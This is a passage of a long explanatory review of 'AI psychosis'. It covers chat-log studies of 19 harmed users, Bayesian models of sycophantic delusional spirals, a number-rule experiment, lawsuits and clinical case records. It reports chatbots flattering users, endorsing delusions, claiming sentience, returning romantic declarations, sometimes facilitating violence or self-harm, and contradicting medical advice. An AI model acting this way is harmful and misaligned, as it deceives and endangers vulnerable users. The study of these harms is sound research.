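Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61 percent of the cases identified at a large medical centre involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. People may be especially vulnerable early in the illness, but younger patients might also use chatbots more, and doctors might ask more questions when a psychosis is new. To support the first explanation, researchers would need to compare the 61 percent with the share of first episodes among the centre's other psychosis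 patients who use chatbots.

### Inside 19 people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, first released in March 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about the conversations themselves. The researchers collected logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm. Many of these users came from the support group, and some were already known from the press. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. GPT-4o wrote most of the replies for which the researchers could identify the model.

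The team drew up 28 codes, such as "the user expresses a delusional belief" and "the chatbot claims to be sentient", and had a language model apply them to every message. Seven people then checked 560 messages, half flagged by the model and half chosen at random, with three people rating each message. The model's labels agreed with the human majority at a Cohen's kappa of 0.566, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The people agreed with each other slightly more, at 0.613 on a similar measure.

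The table gives the results for seven codes. The percentages are averages across the 19 users, so each user counts equally. The last column shows how often most of the human raters agreed with the model when it had given a message in the check that code.

| Code | Share of messages from that side (%) | Flags that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| User expresses a delusional belief | 15.5 | 8 of 12 |
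| Chatbot endorses a delusional belief | 29.4 | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2 | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1 | 11 of 12 |
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0 | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5 | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3 | 3 of 9 |

The codes vary a lot in reliability. The figure for sentience is fairly reliable, but the one for grand significance may be much too high. Across all codes, the model applied a code 49 times in the randomly chosen messages, while the human majority did so only 25 times. The model also missed some cases, including two of the eight messages it had not flagged in the check on users' delusional beliefs. The 15.5 percent figure could therefore be too high or too low.

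Chatbots endorsed delusional beliefs in a larger share of their messages than users did. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which uses the same logs to model how each side influences the other, reports similar shares with all messages pooled, at 28.6 percent for chatbots and 15.3 percent for users. A chatbot that elaborates on everything will repeat a belief even when the user has only asked a short question about it, so the difference doesn't mean that the chatbots held the beliefs more firmly or introduced them.

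The study found that more than 70 percent of chatbot messages were sycophantic, that chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in 33.3 percent of the cases where users expressed violent thoughts, and that 15 of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. These figures come from the authors' summary of the version published at the 2026 FAccT conference, on fairness and accountability in computing, because an early version was inconsistent on all three results.

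The 70 percent figure counts any message with at least one of six codes, including restating what the user had said, which is also a normal way to show understanding. Chatbots also encourage people during routine tasks, and the study had no comparison group of ordinary conversations, so it isn't clear how much more sycophantic these conversations were than average. The summary's claim that over 45 percent of all messages showed signs of delusion is similarly broad, because it includes messages that treat the chatbot as a person or discuss metaphysical themes.

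The figure on violence is alarming, but it comes from only 82 messages in which researchers confirmed that users expressed violent thoughts, and only two users had sent five or more of them. Chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7 percent of these cases. When people checked ten messages that the model had flagged as facilitating violence, they agreed with the label on only three, so the true rate of facilitation could be well below a third. Users also sent 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of those cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9 percent. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

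#### Affection and longer conversations

Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. To allow for the fact that later messages have less conversation left to come, the researchers used the model

log(messages remaining) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × (1 if the message has the code, 0 if not) + *β*₂ × (share of the conversation already over).

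After a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was an estimated two or more times as long as after a message without it. Conversations also tended to last longer when the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

Affection may keep people talking, but the statistical model compares messages from different users as well as messages from the same user, and the heaviest users' conversations contained a disproportionate share of the romantic messages. Romantic messages made up 9.1 percent of chatbot messages when each user counts equally, but about 21.5 percent when all messages are pooled. People who write a great deal may have both long conversations and romantic ones without either causing the other. Comparing the same person's romantic and non-romantic conversations would partly correct for this difference between users.

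Chatbots also tended to return affection. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would express it too within the next three messages were 7.4 times as high as the baseline, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times as high. Part of this, too, reflects the difference between romantic and other conversations. Still, when a chatbot returns a user's declaration of love, it gives the user a reason to think it is conscious.

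### Groups built around "awakened" chatbots

Some people who believe that their chatbot has become conscious find each other on Reddit, Discord and personal websites, where they post conversations, manifestos and symbols attributed to their chatbots. Spirals are a common motif, and outsiders sometimes call the believers Spiralists. Futurism reports that a software developer who later joined the support group searched online for material like this and found hundreds of pages, posts and manifestos from people who seemed to be in a similar crisis.

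Members of these groups share text that a user can paste into a new conversation to bring out an "awakened" personality. The method works in a limited sense, because a chatbot given a mystical script will usually continue in that style. To someone who already believes, the familiar style makes it seem that the same being has returned.

The private logs that Moore and colleagues collected show the same practice. One user asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, pasted it into many conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot then claimed that the message had produced "emergent behavior". Another user invented a greeting to test whether the chatbot was still the same. Six of the 19 users had some kind of ritual, and many feared that the company would erase a chatbot they regarded as unique.

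A member of such a group may not be deluded. The definition of delusion in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, excludes beliefs that are normal in a person's culture. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a 2026 YouGov poll in which roughly 10 to 20 percent of US adults believed that AI systems were already conscious. That belief is a contestable opinion. Someone who believes that their own chatbot has chosen them to free it from captivity, and who gives up sleep and work to do so, is much closer to what psychiatrists mean by deluded.

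A group can also make a false belief easier to sustain. Brooks had trouble keeping up his belief partly because the experts he wrote to ignored him. Someone who posts a similar discovery in a sympathetic forum may instead get enthusiastic replies, some written by other people's chatbots. Unlike the isolated pair in a classic *folie à deux*, that person can find agreement from many strangers.

Nobody has a reliable count of these groups' members. One person with a chatbot can fill a website in an afternoon, so hundreds of manifestos may come from far fewer people. Some participants are also writing fiction or playing a role. Researchers haven't tested whether joining a group strengthens a belief or whether people join already convinced.

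Former believers have built a support group at the Human Line, which about 20 people attend each week. The group vets new members because defenders of AI disrupted its early meetings. Its supporters use a method developed for other kinds of psychosis, listening and looking for common ground before they question a belief. They also give each other a shared account of what happened, centred on the chatbot's behaviour. This can relieve people who feel ashamed, but it may also influence what they later tell researchers and lawyers.

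### The lawsuits

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* counted at least 14 deaths linked to serious cases and five wrongful-death suits against AI companies by early 2026. The links between these deaths and chatbot use come from press accounts. Brooks is one of eight plaintiffs suing OpenAI, according to Futurism. He alleges that ChatGPT is a reckless product that harmed him psychologically and damaged his livelihood.

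In September 2026 a California man brought another case. Prada (2026), in *ChatGPT Allegedly Told a Man Experiencing Delusions That He Was Jesus*, reports his allegation that ChatGPT reinforced religious delusions during a manic episode, before he attempted suicide. His complaint, unlike Brooks's, is about how a chatbot responded to someone who was already ill. Such responses could be harmful even if the chatbot played no part in starting the illness.

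In December 2025, the National Association of Attorneys General warned leading AI companies that "sycophantic and delusional" AI was a danger to the public, and demanded stronger safeguards. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported that month in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms.

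All of these claims are allegations, and a complaint presents only one side, quoting the most damaging parts of a transcript. A verdict might not settle whether a chatbot caused anyone's delusion, because a court could find that the company misled its customers about safety without deciding that question. A settlement might decide nothing. The suits could still produce better evidence than the press has, because courts can order both sides to hand over complete chat logs, medical records and the company's internal safety tests.

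## How can a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together?

The usual explanation is a feedback loop. A user voices an idea, the chatbot agrees and elaborates, and the user grows surer and says more. The chatbot is then responding to a longer and more one-sided conversation. Mathematical models show that such a loop could mislead even someone who reasons flawlessly from each reply, if they trust the chatbot and start out undecided. In the chat logs of 19 people who reported harm, each side's delusional messages helped predict the other's, which is what a loop would produce but could also have other causes.

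### Biases on both sides

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Technological folie à deux* that the failings of both the chatbot and the user are needed to explain the risk. Chatbots tend to validate what users say and to adopt whatever character the conversation suggests. People give extra weight to information that fits their existing beliefs, prefer comforting conclusions, and attribute minds to things that talk.

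Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they suspect their colleagues are excluding them. The chatbot treats the suspicion as reasonable, which strengthens it, so the user's next message is more suspicious. The chatbot then bases its next reply partly on that message. The user may also come to see the chatbot as an understanding friend and doubt it less. If they start seeing less of other people, they will hear less from anyone who might disagree.

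Dohnány's team expects people with mental health conditions to be at greatest risk. People with psychosis, for example, tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Two team members have seen similar dynamics in their own patients with emerging psychosis and mania. The claim about friendship has less support. The team cites a study in which people's answers to general knowledge questions shifted more if they thought the chatbot was intelligent. Thinking it was conscious had less effect.

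The researchers also simulated the loop. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worker whose team had gone to lunch without them, and another played the chatbot. The researchers varied the worker's level of paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six styles, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A separate copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Over 300 ten-turn conversations, more paranoia in a chatbot message predicted more in the worker's next message (a coefficient of 0.374), and the influence in the other direction was slightly stronger (0.450).

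No human took part in the simulation, as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge. Language models tend to continue in the tone of the preceding text, so two copies might well drift together whether or not a person would. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how the chatbot behaves in the loop than of how the user does.

The name *folie à deux*, the old term for a shared delusion, has also drawn criticism. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on, so the comparison may be more figurative than accurate. Dohnány and colleagues say explicitly that they make no strong claim that chatbots have beliefs, so the objection is mainly to the label.

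### A user who reasons perfectly

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling*, by Kartik Chandra and three colleagues, tests whether a user and a chatbot can still build up a false belief when the user has no human biases. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe (*H* = 1) or dangerous (*H* = 0). The truth is *H* = 1. Each round of conversation has four steps.

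1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says they are dangerous 30 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, which are like two headlines from the day's news. Each has a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40 percent chance of pointing away from it.
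3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π, it gives whichever report best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make one up. Otherwise it picks a headline at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief in light of the reply, and the next round begins.

The number π is the chatbot's sycophancy rate, which ranges from 0 for an impartial chatbot to 1 for one that always flatters. The chatbot only validates each statement the user makes. It doesn't know the truth and has no goal of persuading the user of anything.

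Chandra and colleagues define a delusional spiral as a user's rising confidence in a falsehood. They count a spiral as catastrophic if the user becomes at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. They then ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π, in steps of 0.1.

### Twelve confirmations

At first, the user assumes that the chatbot is impartial. A headline that points to danger is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe. Each such reply therefore multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, and each reply that points to safety divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, then after *n* more replies for danger than for safety,

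odds of danger = 1.5^*n*.

With *n* = 11, the odds are about 86 to 1, a probability of 98.9 percent. With *n* = 12, they are about 130 to 1, or 99.2 percent, which counts as a catastrophic spiral. Twenty replies for danger and eight for safety would have the same effect as twelve in a row for danger.

A chatbot that can make things up will easily give these replies. Chandra's team also tested one that reports only true headlines but picks whichever of two better fits the user's view. When the user says vaccines are dangerous, this chatbot can support her unless both headlines point to safety. Each has a 60 percent chance of doing so, which means both do 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6). The chatbot supports the falsehood the other 64 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for an impartial chatbot.

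It also flatters her when she is right, supporting the truth 84 percent of the time. While she is undecided, the two effects cancel out, and 60 percent of its replies point to the truth, the same share as an impartial chatbot's. But once she is more than about 71 percent sure of the falsehood, she voices it so often that most replies support it. Three more misleading replies than truthful ones are enough to make her that sure.

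If such conversations could go on indefinitely, the model's parameters imply that this truthful but flattering chatbot would make about 15 percent of trusting users 99 percent sure of the falsehood at some point. An impartial chatbot would do so for 0.8 percent, by chance alone.

Chandra and colleagues simulated both kinds of chatbot with two kinds of user, one who trusts the chatbot and one who knows it may flatter them.

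| Chatbot | Trusting user | Warned user |
|---|---|---|
| Can make things up | Spirals become more common as π rises, and reach 50 percent at π = 1 | Far fewer spirals, but more than with an impartial chatbot when π is 0.1 to 0.5; the rate declines from 0.6 |
| Reports only truths | Fewer spirals than in the cell above, but still more as π rises | Few spirals, but more than with an impartial chatbot from π = 0.2 |

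To separate the effect of flattery from that of false information, they also simulated a chatbot that made up replies at random, regardless of what the user had said. It also misled trusting users, but less often than the sycophantic chatbot at every value of π above zero. So in the model, sycophancy adds to the harm done by false information.

### Why a warning helps but leaves some risk

The warned user starts by treating every value of π, the chatbot's level of sycophancy, as equally likely. She then estimates π and the answer to her question together. If the replies almost always match what she has just said, she concludes that the chatbot is flattering her, gives its replies little weight and stays undecided.

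A moderately sycophantic chatbot is harder to deal with. When π is 0.3, most replies are honest, and she would be wrong to ignore them. Sometimes the honest evidence points the wrong way for a while by chance, and flattery adds to it. The replies can then look just like those an honest chatbot would give if the falsehood were true. Flattery is even harder to detect when the chatbot uses only selected truths, because it can't agree with her every time. Chandra's team found that warned users were more vulnerable to this kind of chatbot than to one that made things up.

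The remaining risk is small, however. If a user starts at even odds and has an accurate picture of how the chatbot might behave, Bayes' rule implies that she will become 99 percent sure of a falsehood no more than about 1 percent of the time, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. The high rates all come from the trusting user, who calculates perfectly but is mistaken about her source. The "ideal Bayesians" in the study's title can therefore still be wrong about the chatbot. Still, Chandra and colleagues are right that even a slight increase could affect many people when a billion use chatbots.

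Real people who are warned may also do worse than the warned user in the model. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them but carried on, and in some experiments people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy accepted it or even liked it.

### Beliefs that start out unlikely

The even starting odds matter more than any other assumption. They suit a question on which someone is undecided, but few people think there is a 50 percent chance that they are trapped in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues report that a stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer without changing the pattern across conditions. Under the model's rules, a trusting user who starts 10 percent sure of the falsehood has only about a 2 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic spiral, even with a chatbot that always flatters and can make things up. The chance is so low because she at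 first voices the truth nine times out of ten, and the chatbot reinforces whichever view she voices.

The model therefore explains how a chatbot could polarise an undecided person better than how it could lead someone to an outlandish belief. The latter requires something to keep the unlikely idea in the conversation. Perhaps people discuss ideas because they find them interesting, whether or not they believe them. Torres, for instance, began by asking about a well-known theory. If a user kept raising the same idea and the chatbot confirmed it every time, a trusting Bayesian who initially gave the idea a one-in-a-million chance of being true would be more than 99 percent confident in it after 46 replies.

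But that calculation treats every reply as new evidence. Brooks got 50 or more reassurances from ChatGPT, but they came from one source repeating itself, so together they were little more evidence than a single reassurance. Chandra's model leaves out this kind of repetition, because each round in the model brings new headlines.

The other parameters are also arbitrary, as Chandra and colleagues say. Some may understate the risk, because a real chatbot can choose from far more than two facts. With five headlines, the truthful flatterer could support a stated falsehood 92 percent of the time. But the team's rough estimate that π is 50 to 70 percent for leading models may be too high. It comes from a study that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2 percent of cases, but the models changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7 percent.

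Real beliefs are rarely answers to a single yes-or-no question. Brooks's theory grew step by step, and each step made the next seem more reasonable. A model with one fixed question can't represent that growth.

### A test with people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, developed a similar theory and tested part of it on people. In their theory, the chatbot produces examples that would be typical if the user's current guess were true. The average belief across many users stays unchanged, because the examples contain no information about the world. But each user who treats the examples as independent evidence becomes more confident in their guess, whatever it was.

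In one experiment, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind sequences of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were, and it gave them another sequence. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, so they learn nothing about whether their guess is right.

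With ordinary GPT-5.1, 5.9 percent of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent when the chatbot gave random even numbers unrelated to their guesses. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. With a version that praised people warmly but had no instructions about the numbers, 11.8 percent found the rule. This suggests that the choice of examples hinders discovery more than the compliments do.

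The fivefold difference was an exploratory finding. In one of the planned comparisons, people who saw examples chosen to contradict their guess found the rule 14.1 percent of the time, compared with 8.4 percent for those who saw confirming examples, a difference that could be due to chance. A wrong guess in a five-minute number game is also very different from a delusion. But the experiment shows that an ordinary chatbot can leave people surer of a wrong idea without telling them anything false.

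### Who influences whom in real conversations?

It would be unethical to give people delusions in an experiment, so in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Ashish Mehta and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in the chat logs of the 19 people Moore's team had studied. A language model had labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, and Mehta's team used the earlier labels in a conversation to predict the later ones.

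Their model has four pathways: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each to their own later messages. A delusional message gives a push along two of these pathways, and the push fades as the conversation continues. For the user's messages, the model is

log-odds of a delusional message = personal baseline + *β*CH × *z*CH + *β*HH × *z*HH.

Here *z*CH is what remains of the pushes from the chatbot's earlier messages, and *z*HH is what remains of those from the user's own. The *β* values set how strongly each one counts. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages. At each turn, the remaining push is

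*z* now = e^−λ × (*z* before + new delusional messages),

where λ sets how quickly it fades. The half-life, ln 2/λ, is the number of turns it takes for half of the push to disappear, counting only the turns of the speaker who receives it.

The table gives the estimates. The two middle columns, calculated from the model's average values, show how much one delusional message multiplies the odds of delusion in the affected speaker's next message and in the third one after it. The last column shows the average effect of everything earlier in the conversation on each message, in log-odds.

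| Pathway | Strength (*β*) | Half-life (turns) | Odds for next message | Odds for third message | Average accumulated push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.51 | × 1.06 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.70 | × 1.10 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.13 | × 1.53 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.60 | × 1.74 | 1.09 |

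Users influence the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's influence on users is weaker and lasts longer. The difference is smaller than the strengths of 5.68 for users and 1.25 for the chatbot suggest, because the model reduces each message's influence by one turn of fading before it has any effect. On the log-odds scale, the user's influence on the next message is a little over twice as strong as the chatbot's. By the third message, the chatbot's influence is slightly stronger.

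To test whether the chatbot influenced users, Mehta and colleagues compared this model with a one-way version, in which the chatbot still echoes the user but nothing it writes affects what the user writes next. If the chatbot were only an echo, the two versions should have predicted the labels about equally well. The two-way model predicted them better, by far more than chance could explain.

With so many messages, however, even a small improvement is easy to detect. The published scores imply that the two-way model gave the correct label of a typical user message a probability only about 0.8 percent higher, in relative terms, than the one-way model did (for example, 80.7 percent instead of 80). So the logs contain clear evidence that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's, but for most user messages, they add little to a prediction based on the user's own history.

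### The chatbot's agreement with itself

The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest accumulated influence. For about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, its earlier messages had raised the odds of endorsing a delusion more than sevenfold. Once this influence was high, it tended to stay above average for about 17 chatbot messages, compared with four for the user's influence on the chatbot.

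This is plausible because a language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If those replies have called a theory a breakthrough, a reply that treats it as one fits the conversation better than a sudden retraction. Mehta's team compares the chatbot to a flywheel that the user sets spinning and that then keeps the delusion going. This could help explain why Gemini expressed doubt about Brooks's theory in a new conversation but not when it continued the old one.

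Mehta and colleagues conclude that self-consistency sustained delusional content more than sycophancy did. Their figures only partly support this. A single delusional message had a fairly similar lasting effect on the sender's later messages, whether the sender was the user or the chatbot. The chatbot's cumulative effect was nearly three times the user's mostly because chatbots endorsed delusions in almost twice as large a share of their messages, and sycophancy may be one reason they did. The chatbot's consistency can affect a user's beliefs only through what the user reads, and this pathway from chatbot to user is the weaker one.

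Mehta's model may also count some of the effect of a shared topic as influence, because it allows for differences between people but not between one person's conversations. If someone has one conversation about dinner and another about a secret mission, delusional messages from both sides will cluster in the second, even if neither side affects the other. The labelling adds a similar problem. The language model labelled each message using the three before it as context, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could make an ambiguous answer from the user look delusional too.

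Predicting what comes next is weaker than showing what causes it. Economists call this kind of prediction Granger causality, and it can mislead when something outside the data affects both sides. For example, a user who is becoming manic may first write in a way that draws grand replies from the chatbot, then openly express the same beliefs a few messages later. The chatbot's replies would predict the user's beliefs without having caused them. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured cause could distort their model's results. They also note that their labels describe what people wrote, which may not be what they believed.

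The 19 people had all reported harm, so the estimates may not hold for others, including people who talked to a chatbot about a strange idea and then lost interest. The model also leaves out the effect of a chatbot's corrections. At least ten of the 19 had mostly used GPT-4o, and newer chatbots might behave differently. But in *DelusionEval* (Moore et al., 2026), an evaluation built from the transcripts of 18 users, current chatbots still showed behaviour typical of delusional spirals.

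### Adding other people

Chandra's user learns about the world only from the chatbot, and Mehta's logs don't record what friends or relatives said. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, adds a friend to Chandra's model. The user talks to a chatbot for 50 rounds and then to the friend for ten, honestly telling the friend what she now believes. For trusting users, the results were much the same as Chandra's, with 44.5 percent deluded at π = 0.8. Fewer than 0.2 percent of warned users were deluded at any value of π. This is consistent with Chandra's finding of a small remaining risk, because Konigsberg ran at most 1,500 conversations with warned users for each value of π, too few to detect a slight increase.

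After the user had talked to a fully sycophantic chatbot, the friend's average confidence in the truth was 11.4 percentage points lower than if the chatbot had been impartial. Warning the user only reduced this gap to 9.8 points. Konigsberg concludes that wariness protects users but does little to protect the people they talk to, and compares warned users to people who spread a disease without showing symptoms.

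That conclusion doesn't follow from these figures. A fully sycophantic chatbot gives no information about the truth, so half of its trusting users end up right and half wrong. On average, their friends finish at 50 percent, the same as if the user had never opened a chatbot. The 11.4 points therefore measure how much the friend would have gained if the user had had an honest adviser. A warned user mostly stays undecided and has little to pass on, true or false. The friend in the model also trusts every speaker equally, so the model doesn't support Konigsberg's suggestion that friends become less skeptical because a warned user sounds moderate.

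Friends could also pull a user back towards the truth. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models a network of chatbot users who influence one another. It builds on the same researchers' earlier model, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026). In that model, flattery can push a single user past a tipping point into a stable false belief, and strong enough evidence can push them out again. *Teacher Knows It Best* also follows a model by Paul Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up the spiral.

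In the network, a few well-connected "teachers" begin with the same false belief but move steadily towards the truth and ignore pressure from others. They can cause a sudden recovery in a network that would otherwise stay deluded. Ghosh and colleagues calculate that a few influential teachers who learn fast can achieve this sooner than many who learn slowly. They checked the calculation against computer simulations, not data from real people, and the model assumes that everyone else is drawn towards what their contacts believe. Someone who has cut off friends and family, as Torres largely did, has few contacts left to influence them.

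## Do chatbots cause delusions or only shape them?

Chatbots probably make delusions worse in some people who are already ill or becoming ill. It is much less certain that they can bring on delusions in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Doctors have recorded only a handful of cases that suggest they can, and a medical record can't show what would have happened to the patient without a chatbot.

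### Cause, trigger or theme

John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, and two colleagues distinguish four roles a chatbot can play in a psychotic illness. He describes them in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). A chatbot is a catalyst if it sets off symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis, and an amplifier if it worsens symptoms the person already had. It is a co-author if it develops a story with the user that leads to risky acts. Torous's example is a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen, after a chatbot encouraged his belief that he was an assassin. Finally, it is an object if the delusion is about the chatbot itself.

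Østergaard comes closest to the view that chatbots cause delusions. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he says he is "quite certain" that they can do so in people prone to mental illness, but adds that his opinion matters little until researchers have tested the idea. In his 2023 editorial, he imagined someone who stays up all night with a chatbot, works out a plan to save the planet and emails Al Gore. The Danish man whose mania he later described also wrote to politicians.

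Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, put more weight on the person. They use the 1977 stress-vulnerability model, in which people become psychotic when stress exceeds what they can cope with, and genes or early trauma can lower that limit. They hypothesize that a chatbot can add to the stress by keeping someone awake and emotionally worked up, and that it can replace friends who would have voiced doubts, but they make no causal claim. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a similar mechanism, in which a person's vulnerabilities and habits of use combine with the chatbot's flattery and factual errors.

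Others suspect that chatbots mostly give old delusions a new theme. *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, by Kasper Møller Nielsen and Lucy Osler, borrows the phrase "old wine in new bottles" from a 2003 paper on schizophrenia. Delusions involved technology long before chatbots. In 1810 a doctor described James Tilly Matthews, who believed a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. Around 2004, psychiatrists were asking whether the experience of being a webcam was a new form of psychosis.

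Torous accepts the comparison with radio and television up to a point. Some patients believe that the television is talking to them, and nobody concludes that television causes psychosis, but a chatbot really does talk back. Television can supply the theme of a delusion, but a chatbot can also agree with a particular user's version of it. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* distinguishes feeds that select what a person sees, which lend themselves to delusions of surveillance, from chatbots, which invite people to see an intention behind the words.

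### What would tell the explanations apart

Each of these views could be right about different patients, but they predict different patterns in who becomes ill and when.

| Evidence | Chatbots cause delusions in healthy people | Chatbots worsen an existing vulnerability | Chatbots only supply the theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Heavy use comes before any symptoms | Heavy use comes before symptoms get worse | Symptoms follow the same course with or without heavy use |
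| Dose | Risk rises with use in most people | Risk rises with use mainly in vulnerable people | Risk doesn't depend on use |
| Stopping | Delusions tend to fade | Symptoms ease, but the vulnerability remains | The illness continues, perhaps with a new theme |
| History | Many patients have no earlier symptoms or family history | Most patients have some known risk factor | Patients have the same history as others with psychosis |
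| New cases in the population | Rise as chatbot use spreads | Rise, or start at a younger age | Stay the same |

Researchers have hardly begun to test these predictions. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users.

The timing is consistent with ChatGPT helping to cause the Danish man's illness. About three months before he went into hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. His family first noticed a change about a month later. But he was also under strain, with a relative dying, both parents newly ill and a thesis to finish, so Hudon and Stip's model could explain his illness too.

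Timing can also be misleading, because early psychosis changes what people want to know. According to the scoping review, people in a first episode often consult search engines about their delusional perceptions. Someone who now asks a chatbot the same questions could appear to have become ill because of it, even though the illness came first.

Hudon and Stip suggest testing the effect of dose by measuring hours of use, night-time use and emotional intensity, then checking whether these factors matter more for people with a history of trauma or poor sleep. Torous notes that public reports of harm commonly involve conversations of thousands of messages. But long conversations may be a symptom of mania as well as a cause.

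We can learn little from the known cases about what happens when people stop using a chatbot. Patients who give one up in hospital usually get medication and rest at the same time. The Danish man kept using ChatGPT on the ward. Staff saw him improve, but he later said he had still been psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get out.

### Patients' histories

The best evidence on patients' histories comes from *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, looking for mentions of AI in notes from December 2022 to April 2026, and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. In 28 of these patients, chatbot use seemed to have made the psychosis worse. The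 researchers judged the chatbot to be an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in six and a catalyst in three. One case fit none of these roles.

Seventeen of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis (the 61 percent that Dolan reported). In a comparison group of 17 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use, such as looking up recipes, only three were in a first episode. This supports the idea that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness, although long-standing patients also have more appointments at which harmless use might be mentioned.

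People in a first episode of psychosis may have had earlier mental health problems. Twenty-four of the 28 patients had a history of outpatient treatment, so at least 13 of the 17 in a first episode had one too. This fits the stress-vulnerability model better than the idea that chatbots commonly make healthy people psychotic. But the study drew on people already receiving mental health care, so it would tend to miss those who had never needed any.

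Bergson and colleagues calculate that the 28 patients make up 0.013 percent of those who received mental health care, and say that this converges with OpenAI's estimate of 0.07 percent of weekly users. The agreement means little, because their figure counts patients whose doctors wrote about a chatbot over more than three years, while OpenAI's counts users whom a classifier flagged in a single week. They also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024, but by then many more people were using chatbots and doctors had more reason to ask about them. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish a cause.

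Clinicians' impressions differ. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the Vanderbilt team began the study after seeing a rise in patients with AI-related delusions. Torous, who works in Boston, expected a wave of such patients that never came, and he considers catalyst cases "very rare". The two accounts may be compatible, because twenty-four patients in about two years is roughly one a month, which a large hospital might notice even though it is too few to call a wave.

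In the Danish records, 11 of the 38 patients with possible harm had worsened delusions, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Notes describing harm became more common over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater staff awareness.

In at least one case, drugs clearly started the illness, not a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania. A chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that such reports can't establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. That is correct, but contradicting medical advice is dangerous even if the chatbot had no effect on the psychosis.

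### Would a rise in psychosis show up?

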